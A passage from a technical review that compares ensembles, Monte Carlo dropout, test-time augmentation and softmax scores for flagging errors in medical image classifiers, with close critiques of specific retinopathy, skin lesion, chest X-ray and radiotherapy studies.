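The error rates on shifted and ordinary cases help explain this growth. At a ratio of 6, an ensemble of three members that labels by the average logit is wrong on 19% of shifted cases and 3% of ordinary ones, so a queue full of shifted cases contains many errors. With 50 members, the rates are 3.7% and 2.3%. Selecting cases by disagreement still sends reviewers mostly shifted cases, but these are now hardly more likely to be wrong than ordinary ones, and the ensemble labels many of them correctly and with confidence.

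Combining disagreement with the average gave small gains at best. One combined score used the formula for the probability of an error given both the average logit and the spread. It captured at most 3.7 points more errors than entropy. The gain clearly exceeded the variation between simulated studies only for ensembles of up to ten members at a ratio of 6. At that ratio, it fell from 3.4 points with 3 members to 0.8 with 50. This score also used the simulation's true parameters, which a hospital would not know. A logistic regression on entropy and spread, fitted to separate simulated cases, gained little and did worse than entropy alone in several settings.

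The results were similar when Bernardino and Aparicio changed the strength of the signal and the amount of noise. In twelve further settings at a ratio of 3, disagreement alone lost 12 to 66 points, and the formula-based score gained at most 0.8. The losses were smallest when the shared ambiguity and the members' own noise were both larger, which also raised the ensemble's error rate to 11–15%.

The simulations use a different rule for the label than the theorem does, so they don't test it directly. The proof takes the sign of the average logit, whereas the simulated ensembles average the probabilities, as deep ensembles usually do. These rules can give different labels. For example, logits of 3, 3 and −7 have a negative average, but the corresponding probabilities average 0.64. The formula-based score is optimal only for the rule in the proof, so 3.7 points is not the most a combined score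 could gain.

The $1/M$ limit also depends on the model's assumptions. It holds for a fixed amount of shared ambiguity and becomes useless as $s$ approaches zero. The model assumes that the members' own noise is independent within each regime and that the classes are equally common, whereas disease is rare in most screening programmes. Bernardino and Aparicio add that real members can differ in calibration and share systematic errors that the model leaves out. They propose repeating the comparison with three trained deepfake detectors and fixed labels, but have not yet done so.

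## What did the diabetic retinopathy comparison of stacking, dropout and augmentation find?

Tan and colleagues compared the scores on trained networks and real retinal photographs. Their ensemble of ten networks picked out missed disease more precisely than Monte Carlo dropout or test-time augmentation did. On the main dataset, the mean-based score beat the variance-based one with all three methods.

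This is weaker evidence for ensembles than it first appears, because the three systems missed very different numbers of diseased eyes before any referral, and two sets of counts in the paper contradict each other. Another group compared dropout with a deep ensemble on photographs from the same competition, using networks of equal accuracy, and found little difference.

### The photographs and the missing early cases

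The main dataset was the Kaggle competition collection, which Leibig and colleagues had also used. Tan and colleagues divided its 88,702 photographs into 58,125 for development and 30,577 for testing. They also tested on 1,748 photographs from the Messidor-2 collection. Each photograph has one of five grades: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). The networks had to distinguish "referable" disease, meaning moderate or worse, from no or mild retinopathy.

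The boundary between the two classes falls between mild and moderate disease, which are the early stages. To simulate a shortage of early cases, Tan and colleagues kept 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the mild and moderate photographs in the development set. They did not reduce the test set. Their main results come from the 20% setting.

*Incipient Anomaly Detection with Ensemble Learning* (Jin, 2020), a doctoral dissertation by one of the same researchers, gives the number of photographs in each grade. The test set had 19,597 with no retinopathy, 3,135 mild, 6,527 moderate, 637 severe and 537 proliferative. These add up to 144 fewer than the stated total. Moderate disease made up 21% of the test photographs but only about 2.6% of the development photographs at the 20% setting, which is a large, deliberate distribution shift.

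### How they built the three systems

The "stacking" ensemble was a plain average with no second-level model. Its members came from a pool of ResNet-34 and VGG16 networks pretrained on ImageNet. Each network was then trained on a random 80% of the development images, and image size (224 or 384 pixels square) and augmentation strength varied across the pool. Tan and colleagues discarded the networks that performed badly and drew ten at random from the rest. Jin and colleagues state in a companion paper that each ensemble contained members of one type only, so it is unclear whether any single ensemble mixed the two designs. In a dissertation, Jin calls the method a "hyperparameter ensemble".

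For Monte Carlo dropout, they took networks with a dropout rate of 0.25 from the same pool and ran each photograph through a network 50 times. For test-time augmentation, they ran one network on 50 copies of each photograph, with random changes to cropping, brightness, saturation and contrast. The single-network methods had five times as many predictions per photograph as the ensemble, so a shortage of samples is unlikely to explain their results.

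In the simulated workflow, Tan and colleagues assumed that the doctor corrects every missed case among the uncertain negatives.

### Missed disease among the uncertain negatives

With 20% of the early cases kept and a nominal 5% of negatives reviewed, the false-negative precision on the Kaggle photographs was:

| Method | Missed cases among those reviewed, mean-based score | Missed cases among those reviewed, variance-based score |
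|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 820 of 2,285 (35.9%) | 670 of 2,162 (31.0%) |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 passes | 468 of 2,404 (19.5%) | 102 of 1,284 (8.0%) |
| Test-time augmentation, 50 copies | 628 of 2,044 (30.7%) | 384 of 2,054 (18.7%) |

The ensemble called at most about 25,400 test photographs negative, so the 2,285 negatives reviewed were at least about 9% of the total, more than the intended 5%. The procedure Jin and colleagues describe would explain the excess. They chose the cut-off so that 5% of the negatives in the development set exceeded it, but the test set has far more early disease, so more of its photographs exceed the same cut-off.

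The mean-based score had the higher precision in all 75 Kaggle comparisons, which covered three methods, five shares of early disease and five review budgets. With that score, ensembles had higher precision than dropout in every comparison, but they beat augmentation less consistently. With 80% of early cases kept, augmentation was slightly ahead when doctors reviewed a nominal 10% of negatives (28.0% against 27.6%) or 15% (25.3% against 24.3%).

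Tan and colleagues also tried reviewing every photograph that either score flagged. For the ensemble, this added 284 photographs to those flagged by the mean and found 57 more missed cases, a precision of 20%. Going further down the mean-based list was as productive, since the next 1,558 photographs contained 344 missed cases, or 22%. The variance therefore gave the ensemble no useful extra information, as Tan and colleagues concluded.

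Their explanation, that the two scores mostly flag the same photographs, holds for the ensemble but not for dropout. About 87% of the photographs that the ensemble's variance flagged were also flagged by its mean-based score. For dropout, the overlap was about 11%, and few of the photographs that its spread flagged were missed cases.

On Messidor-2 the differences were smaller and the order changed. At the same setting, precision based on the mean was 66.0% for the ensemble, 58.2% for dropout and 53.0% for augmentation. Precision based on the ensemble's variance was almost as high as with its mean, at 64.6%, and slightly higher in a few other settings. Each of these figures is based on only about 60 to 100 photographs.

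### Which eyes each method flagged

Tan and colleagues also looked at the grades of the most uncertain photographs, this time including those called positive. The table gives the composition of the top 5% by the mean-based score on the Kaggle images, with the whole test set for comparison:

| Grade | Ensemble | Dropout | Augmentation | Single network | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 31% | 22% | 62% | 64% |
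| Mild | 18% | 9% | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate | 73% | 52% | 53% | 22% | 21% |
| Severe | 1% | 4% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Proliferative | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Early disease made up 91% of the photographs the ensemble was most uncertain about, compared with 73% for augmentation and 62% for dropout, which suggests the ensemble was best at recognising borderline eyes. These percentages don't directly measure error detection, because calling a mild case non-referable is correct, however uncertain the system is.

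Surprisingly, the single network's most uncertain photographs had nearly the same mix of grades as the test set, as a random selection would. Tan and colleagues instead compared the methods with the whole Kaggle collection, in which 73.6% of eyes are healthy, which makes the single network look slightly selective. A competent classifier should be less certain about moderate disease than about a healthy eye, so this result may reflect how they trained or scored the network more than how single networks behave in general.

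Dropout flagged many healthy eyes, and Tan and colleagues call the reason an open question. They conjecture that much of the disagreement between passes comes from randomly switching off units rather than from difficulty in the photograph. They add that averaging may hide how weak the individual passes are. But averaging didn't remove the problem, since 31% of the photographs with the most uncertain dropout averages were healthy. If a few noisy passes give a healthy eye a high probability of disease, they raise its average as well as its spread. Tan and colleagues used only one dropout rate, so their experiment cannot show whether a lower rate would have flagged fewer healthy eyes.

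All three methods gave most of the everyday photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 higher uncertainty than retinal images. Tan and colleagues conclude that early disease may be harder to flag than images of an entirely different kind.

### Two counts that should match

The paper's main result is that the ensemble reduced missed cases by 29%, compared with 1.3% for dropout and 2.0% for augmentation. The ensemble still missed 1,918 photographs, a fall of about 787. The text mistakenly gives the fall as "1918 people".

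A larger problem appears on comparing the missed cases found with the missed cases remaining. If doctors find 468 missed cases, the total should drop by 468. The remaining counts and the percentages imply how many cases each system missed at the start:

| Mean-based score | Missed before referral | Missed cases found in review | Drop in missed cases | Reported drop | Drop if every found case counts |
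|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 2,705 | 820 | 787 | 29.1% | 30.3% |
| Dropout | 4,514 | 468 | 59 | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| Augmentation | 3,665 | 628 | 74 | 2.0% | 17.1% |

For the ensemble, the number of missed cases found nearly matches the drop in total missed cases. For dropout and augmentation, the number found is about eight times the drop. The mismatch persists at other shares of early disease, and on Messidor-2 it affects the ensemble too. With all early cases kept, for example, the ensemble found 88 missed cases there, but its total fell by only about 9. In one Kaggle row for augmentation, more missed cases remain after a 5% review (2,719) than after a 2% review (2,709), which is impossible if the larger review includes the smaller one.

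Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the smaller drops are hard to believe. Dropout called at most about 27,200 photographs negative, so reviewing 2,404 of them at random would find at least 8.8% of the missed cases, or about 400. If the drop were only 59, the mean-based score would have done far worse than chance. This score ranks negatives by their average probability of disease, so the network would have to give diseased eyes lower probabilities than healthy ones. The counts of cases found are more plausible. By those counts, the ensemble caught about three times the share of missed cases that dropout did, and less than twice the share that augmentation did.

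Dropout did poorly even by the more plausible counts. Its mean-based score found 10.4% of the missed cases in a review of about 9% of the negatives, barely better than chance. Its variance did worse than chance, since 8.0% of the reviewed photographs were missed cases, while a random selection would have contained at least 16.6%. Augmentation's mean-based score did about twice as well as chance, and the ensemble's did about three times as well.

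### What the comparison cannot separate

Before any referral, the ensemble missed 35% of the 7,701 referable eyes in the test set, augmentation 48% and dropout 59%. That is about 1,800 fewer missed cases for the ensemble than for dropout. Tan and colleagues do not report how many false alarms each system raised, so the ensemble may be the better classifier, or its threshold may have led it to label more photographs positive.

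Missing more disease makes high precision easier to reach, so the gap in missed cases does not by itself explain the ensemble's higher precision. But the three systems missed different eyes, and dropout's extra misses may include many that it classified as healthy with high confidence. Scores based on dropout's own outputs could not easily find those. Tan and colleagues did not rank one fixed set of errors with each score or report the AUROC for misclassification alongside accuracy.

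It is also unclear how well the networks performed. The main text reports an AUROC above 0.98 for the dropout networks on the test sets, but the supplement and Jin's dissertation report that figure for most networks on the training and validation sets. The second version fits better with a system that missed 59% of the referable eyes in testing.

The experiment had no deep ensemble because Tan and colleagues could not train networks from random initial weights, so they used pretrained weights for all of them. Their ensemble's members differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show which differences helped, or whether ten networks of one design would have done as well. The selection step also matters because they built the ensemble only from networks that passed it.

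They argue that an ensemble adds little computation in practice, because developers already train many networks while searching for good settings and can reuse them. That is a fair point about training, but at a clinic ten networks still have to process every photograph, though 50 dropout passes would take more computation if the networks were of similar size.

They also did not measure calibration. Jin and colleagues doubt that calibration matters for this task, because the usual corrections preserve the order of the images. That is true when the correction is applied to the ensemble's average, but correcting each member before averaging can change the order. Jin and colleagues only assume that poorly calibrated members have little effect. Neither paper can therefore show whether the ensemble's probabilities were realistic, or whether better-calibrated members would have found more errors.

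Differences in accuracy also make a later study of retinal photographs hard to interpret. *Selective Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with Accuracy-Weighted Deep Ensembles and Entropy-Guided Abstention* (2025) combines seven network designs and uses entropy to filter out uncertain cases. It reports better results than single models both before and after filtering. Because the ensemble was already ahead before filtering, its lead afterwards does not show that its entropy scores are better at ranking errors above correct predictions.

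### Ensemble size and the share of early disease

Jin and colleagues used the same Kaggle photographs to study how many members an ensemble needs and how much early disease its training data must include. They compared single networks with ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 25, although their appendix mentions only sizes 5 and 10 for the retinal images. They set each system's threshold so that it wrongly flagged a fixed percentage of the development set's negatives, between 1% and 10%. This compares missed cases more fairly than a fixed threshold of 0.5, because a system cannot look better merely by calling more photographs positive.

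Ensembles of 25 networks missed fewer early cases than single networks did, and most of the improvement came from the first five members. The networks missed almost no severe or proliferative disease at any ensemble size, so nearly all the missed cases were moderate. Referring cases by the mean-based score left fewer missed cases than referring them by variance at every ensemble size.

Jin and colleagues also tested networks trained without any mild or moderate cases. Adding even a small share of these early cases greatly reduced the misses. The benefit then appears to slow in Tan and colleagues' counts. Their ensemble missed 2,705 referable eyes with 20% of the early cases kept, about 2,370 with 40% and 2,200 with all of them. Training on five times as many early cases removed fewer than a fifth of the misses, and even with all the early cases, the ensemble missed 29% of referable eyes.

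Jin and colleagues advise both lowering the decision threshold to catch more early disease and using the mean-based score to select negatives for review. In this workflow the two steps do the same thing, because the mean-based score acts as a second, lower threshold.

The earlier study *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough for the Detection and Diagnosis of Intermediate-Severity Faults?* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger ensembles caught fewer of the mildest faults under the ordinary rule of choosing the most probable class. Its data came from a building's cooling system and from wine tests, not from medical images. Suppose each member independently gives a mild case a probability of 0.9 with a chance of 40%, and 0.1 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, one member catches the case 40% of the time, an average of five catches it 32% of the time, and an average of 25 only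 15% of the time, because averaging more members brings the result closer to 0.42, just below the threshold. In the study, setting the threshold from the false alarm rate removed most of this loss, and leaving out weak members improved detection further.

In the same study, dropout passes on the cooling data hardly differed from one another, so adding passes changed little. On the retinal photographs, dropout had the opposite problem, producing too much uncertainty on healthy eyes.

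### The same competition with equally accurate networks

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, avoided several of these problems. They used the competition's original training and test sets, as Leibig and colleagues did, and kept all the early disease cases. They trained small VGG-type networks from random starts, nine for each method, so they could include a true deep ensemble. Dropout used a rate of 0.2 and 100 passes. For every method, they referred photographs by the entropy of the average probability, whether the label was positive or negative.

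The single-pass baseline used the same trained networks as the dropout method, but with dropout switched off at test time, so any difference between the two comes from averaging the passes. The last column below, calculated from the accuracies, is the share of all errors that fell in the referred half.

| Method | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy after referring 50% | Errors in the referred half |
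|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 84.2% | 86.1% | 56% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5% | 91.3% | 72% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 89.9% | 67% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3% | 92.4% | 74% |

Before referral, the methods were equally accurate within the experimental uncertainty, so the differences after referral mostly reflect how well they ranked their errors. Dropout and the deep ensemble both did much better than the single pass. Dropout led the deep ensemble by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.9. Averaging the passes of several dropout networks did best, but only slightly better than one dropout network on these photographs. On photographs from India taken with different equipment, dropout and the deep ensemble were again almost equal after half the images were referred (84.1% and 84.3%), and the averaged dropout networks reached 87.1%.

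Filos and colleagues' networks were weak. They classified 84% to 85% of the test photographs correctly, while a program that called every eye healthy would have been right on 80.8%. Stronger networks make different errors, which may be harder to rank. Filos and colleagues' measure also counts both false alarms and missed disease, whereas Tan and colleagues counted only missed disease among negative predictions. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other outright, but Filos and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that dropout is generally as poor at finding errors on retinal photographs as it was in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

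## Do ensembles detect errors better than single models on other medical images?

On most other medical images, ensembles classify slightly better than single models, but their uncertainty scores do not reliably rank errors better. The most carefully controlled benchmark, from 2022, found no consistent gain over the plain softmax probability. Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 favour ensembles, usually over dropout. Most did not test the single network's softmax probability as an uncertainty score, so they cannot show that a clinic needs the ensemble.

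### Softmax against eight other scores on familiar images

For their 2022 benchmark, Bernhardt and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts on each of six datasets. They formed five ensembles per dataset, each averaging three of the five networks. Their confidence score was mean-based, using the average probability of the predicted label. They trained all the networks with a dropout rate of 0.1 after each layer. The dropout score used 10 passes because more brought no notable improvement.

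The table shows how well each system classified the images. The figures are accuracies for the first four datasets and AUROCs for detecting disease for the last two:

| Dataset | Single network | Dropout | Ensemble of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs on CT slices | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.921 |
| Colon tissue slides | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.853 |
| Kidney cells under the microscope | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.682 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.742 |
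| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.877 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.918 |

The ensemble classified better than the single network on every dataset, though on breast ultrasound the gain was far smaller than the variation between training runs (0.020). But neither the ensemble nor any other score consistently beat the softmax probability on AUROC for detecting misclassifications. Bernhardt and colleagues got the same result with two other network designs, DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-50, leaving out three scores that need separate, compute-heavy training.

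The scores detected errors on every dataset, with AUROCs above 0.75. But on most datasets, a cut-off that accepted 80% of the right answers also accepted a large share of the wrong ones.

Even accuracy gains this small can look like better error detection. If the single network and the ensemble both had an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting misclassifications on the kidney cells, the single network would have to raise its AUROC to about 0.785 to match the ensemble's AUGRC.

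The benchmark has three weaknesses. First, each ensemble has only three networks. Second, any two of the five ensembles share at least one network, so the variation between them understates how much newly trained ensembles would differ. Third, the confidence score does not account for the decision threshold in the two tasks with a single disease, pneumonia and retinopathy. Bernhardt and colleagues set that threshold to allow 20% false alarms on validation images, but still used the probability of the predicted label as the confidence score. If the threshold were 0.3, an image with a disease probability of 0.29 would count as negative with a confidence of 0.71, and one at 0.60 would count as positive with a confidence of 0.60. The first image would rank as more certain despite being almost on the threshold, and any missed disease would have a confidence of at least 0.70. This affects both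 the single network and the ensemble, but a score based on the distance from the threshold might have found more missed disease with either.

The result also seems to conflict with the retinal comparison by Filos and colleagues, in which averaging dropout passes found many more errors than a single pass of the same networks. Bernhardt and colleagues included photographs from the same competition, but they claim that no score wins consistently across datasets, which leaves room for a gain on one of them. They also used a dropout rate of 0.1 and 10 passes, whereas Filos and colleagues used 0.2 and 100.

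Later researchers still treat the softmax probability as the baseline that other scores must improve on. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which more elaborate scores rarely detect errors better than single-pass ones.

### Images from new hospitals and scanners

A common argument for ensembles and dropout is that they help most when test images differ from the training images. Bungert and colleagues tested this for dropout in 2023, though not for ensembles. They compared performance on familiar and shifted images for chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells, and lung nodules on CT scans. They created some shifts by blurring, brightening, distorting or adding noise to images, and others by leaving whole hospitals or disease variants out of training.

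They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), given here in per cent, where lower is better. Averaging dropout passes gave a lower AURC than the plain softmax probability in 8 of the 13 test conditions, tied in 4 and gave a higher one in 1. The gains were modest. The AURC fell from 23.1 to 22.1 on chest X-rays from a hospital collection not used in training, and from 6.69 to 5.80 on lung nodules like those in training. All four ties were on skin lesions, where the values agreed to three digits, which suggests that dropout barely changed those networks' outputs. Because the AURC also depends on accuracy, and averaging the passes can change the predicted labels, the gains may not come from better ranking of predictions by confidence.

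Bungert and colleagues averaged three training runs and concluded that none of the scores reliably prevented silent failures. For skin lesions, for example, the AURC was 0.544 on familiar images. It rose to 49.3 for both softmax and dropout on lesion types missing from the training data, which means that the error rate averaged about half over all levels of referral. Dropout could also have opposite effects on two variants of the same shift, improving the results on brightened chest X-rays but worsening them on darkened ones.

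Wang and colleagues compared dropout with ensembles on both familiar and shifted images, using the lymph node slides of Camelyon17. Their deep ensemble had five networks and their dropout model used 10 passes, and they repeated everything ten times. The shifted test set contained about 256,000 small image tiles from two medical centres whose scanners the training data did not include. With the variance of the predictions as the score, accuracy averaged over all levels of referral was:

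| Method | Familiar slides | Slides from other scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 0.908 | 0.957 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| Packed ensemble, 4 members | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Masked ensemble, 4 members | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Batch ensemble, 4 members | 0.977 | 0.973 |

The deep ensemble's large lead on familiar slides may come from a few failed dropout runs. Across the ten runs, the dropout result had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.002 for the ensemble. For example, nine runs at about 0.95 and one below 0.6 would produce that spread. On the shifted slides, where the dropout runs varied much less, the ensemble led by only 0.002.

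The last three rows are ensembles that need fewer computing resources because their members share one network. A packed ensemble splits the network's layers into groups that run side by side, a masked ensemble gives each member a fixed set of switched-off units, and a batch ensemble gives each member a small adjustment to common weights. On the shifted slides, all three scored 0.012 to 0.014 better than five separate networks. But this measure combines accuracy with ranking, so the improvement could come from better classification alone. Wang and colleagues also did not test the softmax probability of a single network.

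### How the cut-off can decide the winner

On skin lesions, the apparent winner depends on how one counts. Asgharnezhad, Tabarisaadi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Automated Skin Cancer Classification*, compared an ensemble of six networks, Monte Carlo dropout, and an ensemble whose members each used dropout. They used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of seven kinds of skin lesion. A large pretrained network, which they did not train further, turned each image into a list of features, and only the small classifiers on top differed between methods. The results below are averages of ten runs with the best feature extractor, on 2,003 test images:

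| Method | Accuracy | Images flagged as uncertain | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 84.2% | 649 | 268 of 317 | 381 of 1,686 |
| Dropout | 84.5% | 816 | 283 of 310 | 533 of 1,693 |
| Both combined | 84.3% | 866 | 292 of 314 | 574 of 1,689 |

The combined method flagged 93% of its errors and the ensemble flagged 85% of its own, but the combined method would have sent a third more images to a doctor. Asgharnezhad and colleagues preferred the ensemble because it had the highest "uncertainty accuracy", the share of classifications that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. The ensemble scored 78.5%, against 72.0% for dropout and 70.2% for the combination. This measure is a poor guide to safety because a method can score higher by flagging fewer images. If the ensemble flagged none, it would score 84.2%, because every right answer would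 count and the errors are few.

A fairer rough comparison averages the share of errors flagged with the share of correct answers not flagged, which estimates the AUROC for detecting misclassification from a single cut-off. This gives 0.81 for the ensemble and 0.80 for each of the others. The ensemble scored 0.005 to 0.028 higher than dropout with all nine feature extractors. This advantage is small, and the methods used different cut-offs, which can affect the estimate. The ensemble was no more accurate than dropout, and Asgharnezhad and colleagues did not test how well a single classifier's softmax probability flagged errors. A support vector machine on the same features, with no uncertainty method, had an accuracy of 84.6%.

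In *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures for deep learning outcome*, MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026) compared all three approaches on much smaller groups of patients, using an ensemble of ten networks, 50 dropout passes and 50 augmented copies. Their networks predicted outcomes after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer from three-dimensional scans and clinical data, and some also used the planned radiation dose. Two models, tested on 241 patients, predicted swallowing problems and dry mouth six months after treatment. Two others, tested on 85 patients, predicted survival and tumour control over two years.

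For swallowing problems, removing the half of patients with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy from 0.8 to over 0.9, with both the ensemble and dropout. The removed half must have contained more than three quarters of the errors, whereas a random half would contain about 50%. Both methods could therefore find errors, but the initial accuracy was weak. Only 22% of patients developed the problem, so a model that always predicted no problem would have an accuracy of 0.78.

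MacRae and colleagues did not rank patients by the entropy of the ordinary single network, so their results do not show that sampling or the extra networks caused the gain. Entropy and variance usually rose as accuracy fell, while mutual information behaved erratically, consistent with its poor performance on the thyroid scans.

Augmentation gave mixed results and lowered the AUROC for predicting swallowing problems from 0.88 to 0.80. MacRae and colleagues suggest that the augmentations did not suit the data. Random noise can imitate a scanner's imperfections, but it is less realistic on a map of planned radiation dose and makes no sense for a patient's clinical record.

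### Calibration did not reliably improve either

MacRae and colleagues also checked the probabilities themselves, using a version of the expected calibration error (ECE) with at least 25 patients in each bin. The ensemble's error was higher than the single network's for three of the four outcomes:

| Outcome | Single network | Ensemble of 10 | Dropout | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowing problems | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
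| Dry mouth | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Survival | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tumour control | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so these numbers don't establish that any method was worse, but they also don't support the idea that averaging ten networks makes medical probabilities more realistic. The ensemble's AUROC for predicting the outcomes was also within 0.02 of the single network's in every case. MacRae and colleagues describe the ensemble as the best calibrated method, but they mean that its uncertainty, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, matched accuracy most closely across groups of patients. They acknowledge that they used the test patients to do this rescaling.

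*Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Laksara and Thayasivam, 2025) reports a far larger gain in calibration on chest X-rays, but one of its figures cannot be right. The study looked for 14 diseases, several of which can appear on one X-ray. It first tried dropout with 30 passes, found it badly calibrated, and replaced it with a mixed ensemble, a plain average of nine networks that differed in design, training loss or random start. It reports an ECE of 0.759 for dropout and 0.073 for the ensemble.

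An ECE of 0.759 is incompatible with the Brier score of 0.063 reported for the same dropout model. In each bin, the average squared difference between probability and truth is at least the square of the average difference, so for a yes-or-no diagnosis the ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, which is about 0.25 here. The ECE calculation may have compared the probability of disease with the accuracy of the predicted label. Most X-rays don't show any given disease, so correct negative predictions with a low probability of disease would then look badly miscalibrated.

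The ensemble had a better Brier score than dropout (0.048 against 0.063), but this score reflects ranking as well as calibration. Laksara and Thayasivam give no calibration figures for an ordinary single network. The ensemble classified the diseases only slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.856, against 0.851 for its best member and 0.836 for dropout. Even this gain may be overstated, because Laksara and Thayasivam chose the nine members from 14 candidates partly by how well they scored on the test images. They split total uncertainty into disagreement between members and uncertainty within members, but did not check whether either was higher for wrong answers.

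The next table sets out what each comparison measured. "Runs" is the number of times the researchers trained the systems being compared:

| Images | Ensemble compared with | Change in classification | Change in calibration | Change in error detection | Single softmax score tested | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six datasets, 2022 | Single network | 0.002 to 0.019 better | Not measured | No consistent gain | Yes | 5 |
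| Head and neck cancer | Single network | 0.01 worse to 0.02 better | 0.04 worse to 0.01 better | Not measured against it | No | 1 |
| Lymph node slides | Dropout | Not separated from ranking | Not measured | 0.067 better on familiar slides, 0.002 on shifted ones, accuracy included | No | 10 |
| Skin lesions | Dropout | 0.35 points worse | Not measured | About 0.01 better | No | 10 |
| Chest X-rays | Best member | 0.005 better | Not measured against it | Not measured | No | 1 |

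Dropout is a doubtful substitute for the softmax baseline because its quality depends on how researchers set it up. Laksara and Thayasivam used a single dropout layer just before the final layer, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues put dropout after every layer. An ensemble can find more errors than badly placed dropout and still find no more than the softmax probability, which needs no extra computation.

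### One larger network instead of several

A fair test of ensembles also has to compare them with other uses of the same computing power. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that one larger network can provide much the same benefits, but they worked with everyday photographs, not medical images.

Abe and colleagues examined a common explanation of why ensembles handle unfamiliar images well. Members trained from different random starts should agree on images like the training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones, which gives a signal that a single network can't provide. They confirmed that members disagree more on shifted images, but each member on its own was also less certain about those images. They then compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, using five-member ensembles of ten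 network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The amount of disagreement was nearly identical, and any differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. The extra disagreement therefore added little warning beyond what the individual networks already gave.

Their second argument uses an exact relation between disagreement and the Brier score. If $B$ is the squared error of a prediction for an image with true label $y$, then

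$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}B(p_m,y)-B(\bar p,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is how much averaging improves on a typical member, and the right side is the members' variance. If the earlier patient, with four members at 0.05 and one at 0.95, is healthy, the members' average squared error is 0.183 and the squared error of their average is 0.053. The improvement is 0.130, which equals the variance. If the patient has the disease, both errors are much larger, but the difference is still 0.130.

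Averaging therefore helps most on images where the networks' predictions vary most. To test whether a larger network helps on the same images, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that performed about equally well overall. The improvements of both over a single ResNet-18 were strongly correlated across images, for both familiar and shifted photographs. The images on which the small networks disagreed were largely those that the wider network handled better.

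Abe and colleagues also compared how a large collection of single networks performed on familiar and shifted photographs. Networks that did better on the familiar photographs did predictably better on the shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same pattern, so they were more robust only to the extent that they were better on the familiar photographs. Results were similar for ensembles of mixed designs and for Monte Carlo dropout. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a convenient way to improve on a given network.

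It is still unclear whether this argument holds for medical error detection. Abe and colleagues measured calibration, Brier scores and performance under distribution shift, but not how well a score ranks wrong answers below right ones. Medical datasets are also often small, and a much larger network might overfit where an average of small ones would not. The breast ultrasound set used by Bernhardt and colleagues, for example, has only 780 images. None of the medical studies in this section compared an ensemble with a single network of the same total size. Bernhardt and colleagues' second round compared the scores on WideResNet-50 alone, so it does not show whether that wider network could replace an ensemble of smaller ones.

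### Comparisons at equal compute

The medical studies usually ran more dropout passes per image than the ensemble had members: 10 against 3 for Bernhardt and colleagues, 10 against 5 for Wang and colleagues, 30 against 9 for Laksara and Thayasivam, and 50 against 10 for MacRae and colleagues. But the ensembles needed several times as much training. A dropout pass can also take less computation than running an ensemble member. If the only dropout layer is near the end of the network, the program can compute the image features once and repeat only the last step. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* reports that a five-member ensemble took about four times as long per image as a dropout model, which is plausible only if the dropout passes shared most of their computation.

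Ensembles can share computation in the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for retinal screening, trains five small classifiers from different random starts on top of one frozen feature extractor, so the ensemble needs little more computation than a single network. It compares them with 50 dropout passes, 20 augmented copies and, unlike most of the recent studies, the softmax probability and entropy of a single pass. Because the five classifiers all use the same features, their predictions cannot differ over information the extractor has lost. Running dropout on every member, as in the skin lesion study and the glioma comparison by Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, takes far more computation because the number of dropout passes is multiplied by the number of members.

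The closest match of computing budgets comes from image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel instead of the whole image. Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested how well each method's uncertainty picked out wrongly labelled pixels. The task was to outline blood vessels in retinal photographs (the DRIVE and FIVES datasets), skin lesions (ISIC 2018) and polyps in the bowel (Kvasir-SEG). The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong pixels with variance as the score:

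| Dataset | Dropout, 6 passes | Dropout, 50 passes | Augmentation, 6 copies | Ensemble, 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.806 |
| FIVES | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| ISIC 2018 | 0.803 | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.896 |
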